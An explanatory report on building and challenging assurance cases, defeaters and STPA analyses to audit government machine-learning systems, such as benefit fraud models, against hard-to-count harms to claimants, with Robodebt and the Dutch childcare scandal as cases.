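# Assurance cases for auditing public-sector machine learning against qualitative harms

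## Government machine learning and harms that are hard to count

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use and setting. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Regulators of railways, nuclear plants and some medical devices expect a safety case before a product enters service, and they also require independent inspection and later monitoring. The same methods could apply to machine learning in government, for instance to a model that selects benefit claims for investigation. The harm there is more often a stopped payment or a letter accusing someone of fraud than a crash or an overdose. Such harms are hard to count, and the agency that causes them rarely learns what happened to the people it dealt with.

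Machine learning is software that learns patterns from past cases and applies them to new ones. Governments use it to rank cases, flag suspicious ones, match records held in different places, and predict what a person is likely to do or need. An official usually makes the decision that follows. *Bridging the gap*, by Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, lists uses including tax audits, child protection, policing, fraud detection and the profiling of job seekers. It also describes a common arrangement in which an agency acts on as many of the highest-ranked people as its staff and budget allow. Whether an official looks at a given person then depends on who else applied and how many reviewers the agency employs, as well as on that person's risk.

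The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits, uses a model of this sort. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance if they cannot wait for their first payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, the model uses the characteristics of each request to estimate the probability that it is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them before DWP pays any money. DWP mixes in a control group of other requests and does not tell the employee the score or that a model sent the request, so that the referral does not bias the employee's judgement.

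### Where governments use it

Much government automation still runs on handwritten rules. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, a review of 200 uses across 11 functions of government, found long-standing rules-based systems, selective use of machine learning and limited use of generative AI. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* reports that adoption is most visible in public services, civic participation and justice, because those areas handle many transactions and deal directly with citizens.

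The United States federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses, 445 of them "high-impact", according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That article counts 56 agencies and growth of 105% in a year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41 agencies and growth of 69%. Brookings cautions that agencies report on their own uses, and do so inconsistently, so the growth rate deserves little weight. The high-impact label, which matters more, covers uses that form "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings found 32 uses that lost their higher-risk status between 2024 and 2025, more than half of them because the agency said the output was not the principal basis for a decision. A model that only flags people could lose the label on the same ground, even if its flag is what stops a person's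 payment. Among the high-impact uses already deployed, more than 85% lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages the risk.

*UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that British departments had published 125 records like the one for the advances model. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) counted one deployed machine learning model at DWP and four in development or testing. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department was testing a model to choose Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a model with a purpose other than detecting fraud, which scans claimants' messages for signs of a risk of harm so that staff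 can answer the urgent ones first.

### How the state differs from a seller

A person who needs a state benefit cannot switch providers the way a shopper who dislikes a retailer's recommendations can. In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) treat the ability to opt out as a separate risk factor, because people who cannot avoid a system may experience its failures more often. They give the example of an essential service that replaces human agents with automated ones trained on the prestige form of a language, when the people most in need of welfare speak only a colloquial form.

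The supplier also has the coercive power to withhold money, demand it back and prosecute. *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), notes that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) will recover any overpayment it finds and may also impose a penalty or prosecute. CPAG's *Risky business* reports on claimants who went without benefits for months after DWP flagged them as a high fraud risk.

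Public law commonly expects officials to give reasons. Brookings contrasts an ordinary database query, whose logic an administrator can trace, with an AI system that suggests a denial or an investigation for reasons nobody can easily explain or reproduce. Courts have begun to rule on automated decisions about benefits. South Africa's High Court held the automated vetting for a relief grant unconstitutional, and the government has appealed, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Public systems also differ from private ones because they answer to many groups with conflicting agendas, as Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues stress in *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (2024). A company can decide for itself, within the law, what counts as good enough, while a benefits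 agency has to satisfy claimants, taxpayers, ministers and courts.

### An invented benefits agency

In a hypothetical example, an agency handles 1,000,000 claims a year, and a model holds 20,000 of them for review before payment. Reviewers find errors in 5,000. The other 15,000 are false alarms, meaning that the model flagged people whose claims were correct, and those people waited for money they were due. Three flags in four are false alarms, yet only 1.5% of all claimants suffer one. Both figures are accurate, but the second makes the model look better. Not all of the 5,000 errors are fraud, since some claimants will have misread a form. Nobody knows how many of the 980,000 claims that the agency paid without review also contained errors, a problem that statisticians call selective labels.

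The numbers are plausible. The National Audit Office reports that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 under Targeted Case Review, DWP's programme of checks on Universal Credit claims, were incorrect, so four in five were correct. The programme works differently from the invented agency's holds, so only the hit rates are comparable. DWP publishes no hit rate for the advances model. It says the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as a random control group, but the model's hit rate would be 3% if the control group's were 1%, and 24% if it were 8%, and the share of false alarms differs a good deal between the two. DWP also withholds the number of requests the model refers, citing an exemption in freedom of information law, so outsiders cannot work out the real counterpart of the 15,000.

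DWP publishes one figure on waiting. High-risk requests that an employee later approves take a median of one day longer than those that go through automatically. This is somewhat reassuring, but some people could still wait for weeks with a median that low, and an assurance case would need information about them.

### Three senses of "cannot be quantified"

A harm is a loss suffered by a person or group, such as eviction after a stopped payment. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as payments on hold with no working route of appeal. Tan and colleagues use the standard definition of risk, the consequence of an event combined with its likelihood, so calculating risk requires a number for each. A harm is qualitative if nobody can give a defensible number for its size or likelihood before deployment. People use the phrase "cannot be quantified" for such harms to mean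 at least three different things.

Calling a harm hard to count may mean that it has no agreed unit. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a claimant describes what repeated reviews did to her, although the department knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. Nothing in her account shows that a model chose her claim for review, but the harm would be the same if one had. An agency can count complaints or ask people to rate their distress from one to ten, but a complaint count mostly measures who is willing to complain. Courts put sums of money on distress, but they do so after the event to settle a particular dispute, so their awards don't give an agency a rate for weighing savings against humiliation. Tan and colleagues warn that impact assessments tend to define impact in ways that suit computation, and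 lose people's trust when they miss the harms that matter.

Eviction is different because evictions can be counted, but the invented agency doesn't know how likely a held payment is to lead to one. To estimate that probability, the agency would have to link its files to housing records and work out which tenants would have lost their homes anyway. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 for each false alarm, the model causes one or two evictions a year. At 1 in 1,000 it causes 15, and at 1 in 100 it causes 150. The agency has no evidence to choose between those rates, so any "expected number of evictions" would be a guess.

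The remaining possibility is that nobody foresaw the harm. Suppose claimants learn that reporting a change in earnings tends to trigger a hold, so they stop reporting changes. Their records drift out of date and they build up debts to the agency, which the model then treats as a sign of risk. Delfos and colleagues point to earlier research on this kind of effect, in which a new system changes the behaviour of the people around it. Studying the system's technical parts alone cannot account for that change. Such a harm may be quite easy to count once somebody notices it, but until then it will not appear in any risk table.

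Delfos and colleagues draw on system safety, the engineering tradition that treats harm as a failure to control a whole organisation and its technology. It holds that probabilistic risk analysis leaves out factors that are hard to quantify, and that engineers should put fixing those factors ahead of measuring them. The obvious objection is that an agency cannot afford to fix everything, and the benefits of checking claims can be measured in money. The National Audit Office gives savings of £581 million from Targeted Case Review over three years. DWP argues that claimants benefit too, because a check before payment spares them a debt later. The objection has force, but it also shows that harms nobody has counted tend to lose out when they are weighed against savings in pounds.

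### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran in the second half of the 2010s, produced harms of all these kinds. It was automated but did not use machine learning. *Good decision making*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, uses "automated decision-making" for any algorithmic process that makes decisions, with or without human input, which includes Robodebt's fixed arithmetic. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits, and raised a debt based on the difference. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months with no earnings would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits.

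*Скандал Robodebt* (Нестеренко, 2026), produced for a Ukrainian broadcaster, recounts how hundreds of thousands of people received demands for money they did not owe. They had to disprove the debts themselves, which could take months of gathering documents. Some paid the false debts to stay out of court, and some took their own lives. The government conceded that the Robodebt scheme was unlawful and paid compensation only after years of litigation.

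The false debts could be measured in money, and testing the averaging rule against a few hundred real payslips would have exposed them. The same test would have missed the burden of disproving the debts, which left people afraid for months. That burden came from the letters and procedures around the calculation, much as in the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, and a learned model used within the same procedures could have done the same damage.

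### Rare, late or never recorded

Even a harm with a clear unit can be missing from an agency's evidence because it is rare. Suppose that one false alarm in 5,000 ends in a catastrophe for the person concerned. The invented agency would cause about three such catastrophes a year, but a pilot that produced 1,000 false alarms would have an 82% chance of showing none. Detecting such rare harms requires more cases, perhaps pooled across agencies.

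Other harms appear long after the agency has paid the claim and closed the file. A tenant may be evicted only after rent arrears build up, the landlord gives notice and a court hears the case. Research can also be slow. DWP has expanded Targeted Case Review rapidly since 2022, but the first empirical study of it appeared four years later, in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026). The study is based on interviews with 22 claimants in a scheme that will reach millions, so it can reveal kinds of harm but not how common they are.

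Other outcomes are not recorded at all. In 2023, DWP said in reply to an information request cited by CPAG that it kept no data on how long it took to contact claimants under review. In October 2026, a member of parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what share DWP had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristics. DWP replied that it does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That is consistent with the advances model, which sends requests to a reviewer rather than an investigator, but the wait happens at review, and the reply gave no information about that stage. Studying more cases or following them for longer will not fill this gap unless somebody decides to keep the record.

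### Four ways of checking a system

An impact assessment is a structured forecast of whom a system could affect and how, usually made before deployment and often as a questionnaire. Canada's compulsory version has 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of such methods by a British research institute.

In an audit, someone other than the people who built a system examines it or its records against stated criteria. The Ada Lovelace Institute uses the word broadly, for anything from a technical test of inputs and outputs to a study of how a system changes the institution around it. Choosing the criteria is a large part of the work in each case. If an audit of the invented agency's model tested only accuracy, the model could pass even though 15,000 people were waiting.

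Post-market surveillance is the organised collection and analysis of evidence about a product in use. The term comes from medicines and medical devices, where some side effects appear only after many thousands of people have used the product. It tracks what is happening to people now. For the invented agency, that means finding out how long the 15,000 people waited and what they went without in the meantime, which no payment system records.

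An assurance case sets out the reasons to believe that a system is acceptable for a particular use in a particular setting. The agency might argue that a hold never leaves a claimant without money for food, and cite the length of past holds and a test of its emergency payments as evidence. The forecast, the audit and the surveillance data can each support that argument or give a reader grounds to reject it.

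## How an assurance case is built and challenged

Safety engineers sometimes inherit test reports, reviews and sign-offs that nobody has connected to a conclusion. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (Safety-Critical Systems Club Assurance Case Working Group, 2021) calls this "evidence without argument". People building an assurance case usually start with the conclusion. They state it as one claim about the system, split it into smaller claims, and keep splitting until a document or a measurement can support each one directly.

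### Toulmin's model and the two notations

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a model of everyday argument in the 1950s in which someone makes a claim and offers data to support it. If asked why the data support the claim, the speaker supplies a warrant, which is a general rule that permits the step, and perhaps backing for the rule. A qualifier such as "probably" limits the claim, and a rebuttal describes circumstances in which the rule fails. For example, an official might say that a claimant can buy food this week because the agency sent her an emergency payment on Monday. The warrant is that people can spend money sent to them. That rule fails if her account was overdrawn and the bank kept the payment.

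Researchers at the University of York drew heavily on Toulmin when they began to develop Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. An argument in GSN is a diagram with six kinds of element. The main alternative, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), has three.

| GSN element | What it contains | Nearest thing in CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (rectangle) | A claim that is either true or false | Claim |
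| Strategy (parallelogram) | How the smaller claims support the larger one | Argument |
| Solution (circle) | A reference to an item of evidence | Evidence |
| Context | The scope of a claim, or the meaning of its terms | No separate element |
| Assumption (oval marked A) | A statement the authors deliberately leave unsupported | A claim marked as an assumption |
| Justification (oval marked J) | Why the authors chose a claim or a strategy | Written explanation beside the argument |

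Solid arrows in GSN mean "supported by", and hollow arrows mean "in the context of". The arrows may not form loops, so no claim can support itself, even through other claims. An assumption applies to everything below the point where it is attached, so a doubtful assumption at the top affects the whole case.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an argument in CAE as a rule that bridges the gap between what people know or assume and the claim they are investigating, which is close to Toulmin's warrant. A GSN strategy only describes the step, and authors may leave it out where the step seems obvious. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) allows five kinds of step in a CAE argument: making a vague claim concrete, substituting one claim for another, decomposing a claim into parts, calculating a value,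 and bringing in evidence. Having only five kinds makes it easier for a reviewer to see what each step needs.

A tidy diagram can contain a bad argument, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that using Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) does not establish that the argument is true.

### Building the agency's case

The engineer Tim Kelly divided the construction into six steps, which authors repeat at each level until they reach evidence. The first is to choose the top claim. For the invented benefits agency, "the model is accurate" would be too narrow, because an accurate model can still leave people hungry. "The system is fair and safe" would be too broad to test. A better claim is that whenever holding a benefit claim for review leaves someone without money for essentials, that person gets a timely remedy. A single claimant who runs short and gets no help in time would disprove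 it.

The second step is to define the context. In the SCSC handbook's running example, an industrial press is "acceptably safe to operate" in a named plant. The handbook defines the press, its operation and the plant at this step, and uses the rest of the argument to spell out "acceptably safe". The agency can't as safely leave "essentials" and "timely" to be defined later, since an official could stretch either word after something had gone wrong.

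The third and fourth steps are to choose a strategy and give the grounds for it. In the press example, one strategy is to deal with each known hazard in turn, such as an operator's hands getting caught under the plunger, and another is to show compliance with the relevant standards. The agency could also go hazard by hazard, but here it follows a claimant from the start of the hold to the end of the review. The last two steps, writing the sub-claims and finding evidence for them, complete the tree. All the evidence in the tree is invented.

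- C1. Holding claims for review leaves no claimant without money for essentials and without a timely remedy.
  - Context: 20,000 holds a year under the current model. "Essentials" are food, heating, medicines and rent. "Timely" is within 48 hours of asking for help.
  - Assumption: claimants can spend an emergency payment as soon as the agency sends it.
  - Strategy: follow the claimant from the start of the hold to the end of the review.
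  - Justification: a claimant can be left without money and without a remedy only if C2, C3, C4 or C5 is false.
    - C2. Every claimant learns of the hold, and how to ask for an emergency payment, on the day it starts.
      - E2. Delivery records, and a test in which 60 out of 60 claimants understood the notice.
    - C3. Every claimant who asks for an emergency payment gets it within 48 hours.
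      - E3. Payment times for 300 of last year's 3,000 requests, all under 48 hours.
    - C4. The emergency payment covers a household's essentials for 14 days.
      - E4. A survey of spending in 400 claimant households.
    - C5. Every review ends within 14 days.
      - E5. Dates for all of last year's reviews, the longest of which took 13 days.

The four sub-claims depend on one another. For example, the emergency payment lasts 14 days, so it is enough only if the review is over by then. If the dates in E5 had shown that 3% of reviews took longer, the agency could have claimed only that 97% of reviews end in time, and it would have had to rework every claim above that one. It would have had to remove "no claimant" from C1, because 600 people a year might run out of money again before a decision. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recommends weakening claims in this way when authors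 cannot find the evidence they need, although this is uncomfortable for an agency that has already announced the stronger claim.

Claimants can read all of these lines without special training, which matters because they are the people at risk. The ICO's *Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator that is now under review, suggests giving a plain summary to people affected by a decision and a detailed version to auditors. Its example of a claim, which concerns fairness, is that the outcome a model predicts does not reflect structural bias. C1 covers only money and remedies, so the agency would need separate branches for fairness, humiliation and wrongful suspicion.

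### The argument about the model

The model barely appears in the tree, but C5 depends on it because the number of holds determines how long reviewers take. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents a method from York for this part of a case, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Its six stages follow a learned component from its first definition to its use, and each has a template argument that the developers fill in as they work. The worked example is a system that recognises road signs for a self-driving car, where confusing a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph one could kill someone.

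Developers first set the scope by describing what the component does, what surrounds it, and which hazards it could contribute to. They then turn the safety requirements of the whole system into requirements on the model. For the agency, this second stage might produce a weekly limit on holds. The model now holds about 385 claims a week. If reviewers could clear 400 a week and a retrained model held 500, the queue would grow by 100 a week and reach 800 claims, or two weeks' work, after eight weeks. Anyone whose claim joined the queue after that would wait more than 14 days, and C5 would be false. The new model might well be more accurate than the old one, so an accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

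The third stage covers the data, the fourth the training, and the fifth the verification of the trained model on cases it has not seen. These stages suit a benefits model less well. A person can look at a photograph of a stop sign and label it correctly, but the agency has only selective labels, so its training and test data both lack the claims that nobody reviewed. AMLAS can require the developers to state this gap in writing, but it provides no way to fill it.

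In the last stage, developers check that the component still meets the system's requirements once it is part of the working system. For a benefits model, that system includes the staff, the letters and the payment software. At any stage, developers may have to return to an earlier one because of what they find.

The stages about scope, requirements and deployment are therefore the most worth borrowing. Experience in aviation supports this. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has happened because someone failed to verify that the system met its safety requirements. Investigators traced system failures to the requirements themselves, as in the Boeing 737 crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn against drawing a system's boundary around the equipment or the algorithm and leaving out the service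 it belongs to.

AMLAS relies on an earlier analysis for its list of hazards, and it mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed. A model that keeps learning in use, or a chatbot built on a large language model, would need other guidance. Lee and colleagues note that a supplier may update bought-in AI without the owner's control. An agency could then be relying on an assurance case for a model it no longer runs.

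### Three ways to attack the case

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Prakken's *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments* distinguishes attacks on a conclusion, on a premise and on an inference. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's *Eliminative Induction* brought the same division into assurance cases, illustrating it with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater, such as "Tweety is a penguin", contradicts the conclusion. An undermining defeater, such as "Tweety is actually a bat", attacks the evidence. An undercutting defeater, such as "Tweety belongs to a species that flies, but is too young to do so", accepts the evidence but attacks the inference.

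Goodenough and his co-authors start a rebutting or undercutting defeater with "unless" and an undermining defeater with "but". Here is one of each type for the agency's tree.

- D1, rebutting C3: unless a claimant who asks before a holiday weekend has to wait until it is over.
- D2, undermining E4: but the survey included only six households that run medical equipment at home.
- D3, undercutting the justification under C1: unless claimants who run out of money are afraid to ask for help.

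D1 comes from the complaints file. A claimant asked for an emergency payment on a Friday evening and received it the following Tuesday, after a public holiday. The sample in E3 contained no such case, which is unsurprising. If ten of the 3,000 requests were made on evenings like that one, a random sample of 300 would miss all ten about 35% of the time.

*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) lists the possible responses to a finding of this kind. The developers can fix the system, restrict the claim, show that the finding is mistaken, or accept less confidence. Restricting C3 to ordinary weeks would be honest, but it would not help someone without food on a Saturday. The agency instead fixes the system by opening a weekend payment desk. It then checks every request over the next two holiday weekends, finds that all the payments arrived in time, and marks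 D1 as resolved.

D2 is harder to remove. The survey included only six households with medical equipment, which is too few to set a rate, and such households may have much larger electricity bills than it suggests. A larger survey would take months. In the meantime, officials can increase a payment within 48 hours if a claimant explains that it is too small. The agency accepts D2 as a residual doubt, meaning one it has not removed but is prepared to tolerate. It records who accepted the doubt, why, and when they will review it.

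D3 defeats the case as written, because all four sub-claims can be true while a frightened claimant has no money and asks nobody for help. The payment log does not show these people, since it covers only the 3,000 who asked. The agency therefore telephones 200 of the other 17,000, and 14 say they went without food or heating because they thought that asking for money during a fraud check would look like an admission. If the sample is typical, this happens to about 1,200 people a year.

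The agency could narrow C1 to claimants who ask for help. That would make the argument sound again, but it would no longer cover those 1,200 people. It could instead automatically send a £200 emergency payment with every hold. The agency would then advance £4 million a year, £3 million of it to the 15,000 people whose claims are correct and who are due the money anyway. This second option keeps the top claim intact, but the agency would have to search for defeaters again, since reviewers may feel less urgency once they know claimants have some money.

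D3 also affects D2. The agency accepted D2 because households with high costs could ask for more, but it now knows that some people do not ask. It has to reopen D2, even though nothing about the survey has changed. Links like this are easy to miss if each doubt has its own owner and its own file.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group notes that people often challenge valid evidence in a case when the fault is in the inference drawn from it. The agency's log of emergency payments, for example, was accurate, so an auditor who spent a week checking its timestamps would have found nothing wrong.

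### How much confidence is enough

Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence by the doubts that people have identified and removed. In their example of a medical device's keypad, four of six doubts have been removed, so confidence is "four out of six". They insist that this is not a fraction, and it has little to do with the probability that the claim is true. After the telephone survey, the agency's confidence would be one out of three. The agency could add 17 trivial doubts, dismiss them all and report 18 out of 20, with 1,200 people still going without. *Eliminative Induction* treats the remaining doubts as more informative than the total, which is clearly right for the agency. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) identifies another weakness, that nobody has defined how much confidence should rise when a doubt is removed.

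Bloomfield and Rushby proposed *Assurance 2.0* (2020) after finding that traditional cases worked poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. It keeps the claims, arguments and evidence of CAE but sets stricter rules for joining them. Wherever possible, the sub-claims must logically guarantee the claim above. If they only make it likely, whoever writes the case must mark the step and take special care with it. Most steps also need a side-claim, which states the condition under which the step works.

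Under these rules, the justification line in the agency's tree would become a side-claim that somebody has to defend. That might have exposed D3 sooner. Readers can easily overlook a remark in the margin that a claimant can suffer "only if C2, C3, C4 or C5 is false", but an official who has to support it will probably wonder about people who never ask.

Evidence comes in two layers. The measured claim is what a test found, for example that 60 out of 60 readers could explain the notice. The useful claim is what the agency wants to conclude, namely that claimants in general understand it. Bloomfield and Rushby offer two formulas for how strongly evidence E supports a useful claim C, one from the economist John Maynard Keynes and one from the statistician I. J. Good:

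Keynes: log [ P(C given E) / P(C) ]

Good: log [ P(E given C) / P(E given not-C) ]

Keynes's measure needs a probability for the claim before anyone has seen the evidence, and the agency rarely has one. Good's measure compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. If the notice confused nobody, all 60 readers would certainly pass. If it confused one reader in 20, they would all pass only about 5% of the time. That makes the result about 22 times as likely if the claim is true, and the base-10 logarithm of that ratio is 1.3, which is strong support. If the notice confused one reader in 1,000, all 60 would still pass 94% of the time, and the logarithm would fall to 0.03. With 20,000 holds a year, one in 1,000 is 20 people. The test is therefore good evidence against widespread confusion but almost no evidence for the word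 "every" in C2.

A finished case must pass four examinations, which Bloomfield and Rushby list as logic, probability, challenge by defeaters, and residual risk. Logically, the argument must be "indefeasibly sound", meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. They describe the available methods for assigning a probability to a whole case as fairly weak. The case's developers must either refute each defeater or accept it as a residual risk, and they must eliminate all but the negligible residual risks. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats Bloomfield and Rushby's view that no single measurement can capture confidence.

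The agency's case could not have met the logical standard before the telephone survey, since 200 calls were enough to overturn it. A public body that seldom learns what happened to people will often have a case that fails the standard for the same reason. It can still use the standard to decide what to find out next, by looking for the easiest information to get that would change its conclusion.

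Assurance 2.0 leaves the thresholds to its users. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied the method to a case about the misuse of AI for cyber attacks. One claim in the case was that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day, and the evidence for that claim had a defeater. For the exercise, the researchers assumed that the remaining doubt was minor and concerned late detection rather than missed attacks, so the method let them ignore it when weighing the evidence. They also found no guidance on how much weight would be enough. The agency could not make the same assumption, because a late payment is itself the harm for a claimant without food.

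### Studies of real defeaters

People who write a case tend to want it to succeed. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, give confirmation bias as a reason to search for defeaters deliberately, and a checklist could help with the search. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, compiled one from literature published between 2004 and 2024. Few organisations publish their cases, and many of the papers that did contain part of a case mentioned no defeaters. The final sample was six safety arguments from ten papers, including the team's own work on small drones. Two of the researchers coded the defeaters independently and then agreed on seven categories:

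- logical fallacies
- changes or faults in the operating context
- invalid evidence
- defective requirements
- weaknesses in the system's structure
- deliberate attack
- uncertainty

Most of the taxonomy's examples concern drones, but several also apply to public agencies. It lists arguing from ignorance as a fallacy, as when someone concludes that a battery is healthy because it has never had a fault. An agency makes the same mistake when it treats a lack of complaints as proof that nobody suffered. "Data drift", listed under invalid evidence, would cover a model trained before a change in the benefit rules. The taxonomy has no obvious place for fear of asking for help. The nearest category includes human error, but a claimant who stays silent during a fraud check has not made an error in any ordinary sense. Because the taxonomy rests on six arguments, all from safety engineering, it is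 a reasonable way to start an agency's first meeting but a poor test of whether the agency has found everything. The researchers also note that the categories overlap and could limit what people think of.

Finding a defeater is of little use if nobody can later work out what it meant. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers on how people record defeaters and derives 16 criteria from them. The resulting form has six questions (what, why, who, when, where and how) and a status field, with values such as open, mitigated or residual. The researchers tried it on a drone and on a molecular program, in which DNA strands carry out a computation, and published 12 more cards from seven safety-critical systems.

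The drone card concerns a system that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The original argument assumed that more sensors meant more reliability. Filling in the "why" field revealed an exception, since combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors. A card for D3 would record that the agency had assumed people in need would ask, that the telephone survey showed otherwise, and that accepting D2 had depended on the same assumption. A new official considering cutting the automatic payment to save money could then see why it exists.

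The 2026 study also found that several defeaters in the literature were too vague to use, amounting to "Unless it doesn't work." The form makes such entries harder to write because it requires an explanation of how the failure would happen and whom it would affect. It offers less protection against what the researchers call defeater hacking, where a team fills its records with minor doubts that it can easily resolve and leaves out the serious ones. The researchers have not yet run a user study, so nobody knows whether people who use the cards find more of the serious doubts.

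## Tracing how a government system comes to harm people

An assurance case deals only with hazards that someone has already identified. The hypothetical benefits agency had to telephone claimants to learn that they were afraid to ask for emergency money, and by then the harm had happened. Analysts can sometimes find such a problem earlier, without measuring anything, by working through a description of who controls what.

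System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for tracing how a system comes to cause harm. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) starts from the observation that a system can cause a loss while all its parts work as intended. In one of its examples, a car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When some customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's movement triggered the devices and the cars were disabled, though no part of any car had failed. The ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived.

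### The four steps

Analysts begin by naming the losses, which are things the people involved would find unacceptable. Losses include harms to claimants, but also failures that matter to taxpayers. The agency might choose these:

- L1. A claimant goes without food, heating, medicines or a home.
- L2. The agency treats an honest person as a fraud.
- L3. The agency pays large sums to people who are not entitled to them.

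They then describe the hazards and link each one to the losses it could cause:

- H1. A claimant has no money for essentials and no working way to get any from the agency (L1).
- H2. The agency's records describe someone as a suspect without current grounds (L1, L2).
- H3. The agency pays claims that it has good reason to doubt (L3).

Leveson and Thomas say a hazard should be a state of the whole system that its operators can do something about. The agency has no control over landlords, so eviction is a loss rather than a hazard. A broken printer is a possible cause of a hazard, and they leave causes for later so that analysts don't settle on the obvious ones too soon. They advise against using the word "unsafe" to describe a hazard, because it leaves the danger unspecified, and against listing more than about ten hazards. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint that the system must satisfy.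 For H1, that constraint is close to the top claim of the agency's assurance case.

A system state counts as a hazard if it would lead to a loss under the worst conditions, such as when a household has no savings in January. Analysts don't need to know how many households are in that position, quantify humiliation, or estimate the probability of eviction. This makes the method well suited to qualitative harms, although it leaves the ranking of hazards for later.

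The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what feedback they get in return. Each controller, whether a person or software, decides what to do based on its current picture of the situation. In the agency, ministers set a savings target, managers set the weekly number of holds, software places the holds, and reviewers lift them. Reviewers report how many errors they found and how quickly they worked. Nobody reports whether people whose payments are on hold can afford to eat, so the diagram has an arrow going down to the claimant but none coming back.

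The third step is to ask how each control action could be dangerous if it were missing, wrong, mistimed, too long or too short.

| Control action | Missing | Wrong | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a payment | The software pays a claim made in a stolen name (H3) | The software holds a correct claim from someone with no savings (H1) | The hold starts just before a public holiday, when nobody can answer questions (H1) | The hold continues after a reviewer has cleared the claim (H1) |
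| Send emergency money | A claimant has run out of food but has not asked for help (H1) | The amount is too small for a household with medical equipment (H1) | The money arrives after the weekend (H1) | Does not apply to a single payment |
| Mark a record as suspect | A reviewer finds a forged document but leaves no mark (H3) | A reviewer marks someone who misread a form (H2) | A reviewer adds the mark before finishing the review (H2) | The mark stays after a reviewer has cleared the claim (H2) |

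Every entry needs a context, because designers would have left out an action that was always dangerous. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to keep an entry even when a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may fail. For example, "The money arrives after the weekend" stays in the table after the agency opens a weekend payment desk.

In the last step, analysts write scenarios that explain how each of these things could happen. An official might fail to send money to a hungry claimant because the official sees only requests and cannot tell a silent claimant in need from one with savings. The claimant might stay silent for fear of looking guilty. Other scenarios concern sound decisions that never take effect. For example, a reviewer might clear a claim on Friday, but the software releases payments only on Mondays. Newcomers often get stuck at this step. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas,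 2025) offers a more formal pattern for writing scenarios and looking for gaps.

The agency could have written the scenario about the silent claimant before it held any payments, but it would still have needed the telephone survey to learn how many people the problem affected. Such scenarios are also much easier to write once somebody knows what went wrong, and the same doubt applies to studies of real scandals.

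### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays a benefit that helps parents with the cost of childcare. Under a policy that relied on a risk-detection algorithm, it wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 recipients as deliberate fraudsters (Bouwmeester, 2023, *System failure in the digital welfare state*). Many of them fell into financial and emotional destitution. The scandal became public in 2018 and brought down the government in 2021. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) lists problems beyond the algorithm: harsh rules, ruthless recovery of money, obstruction of legal procedures and a failure to act when people raised the alarm.

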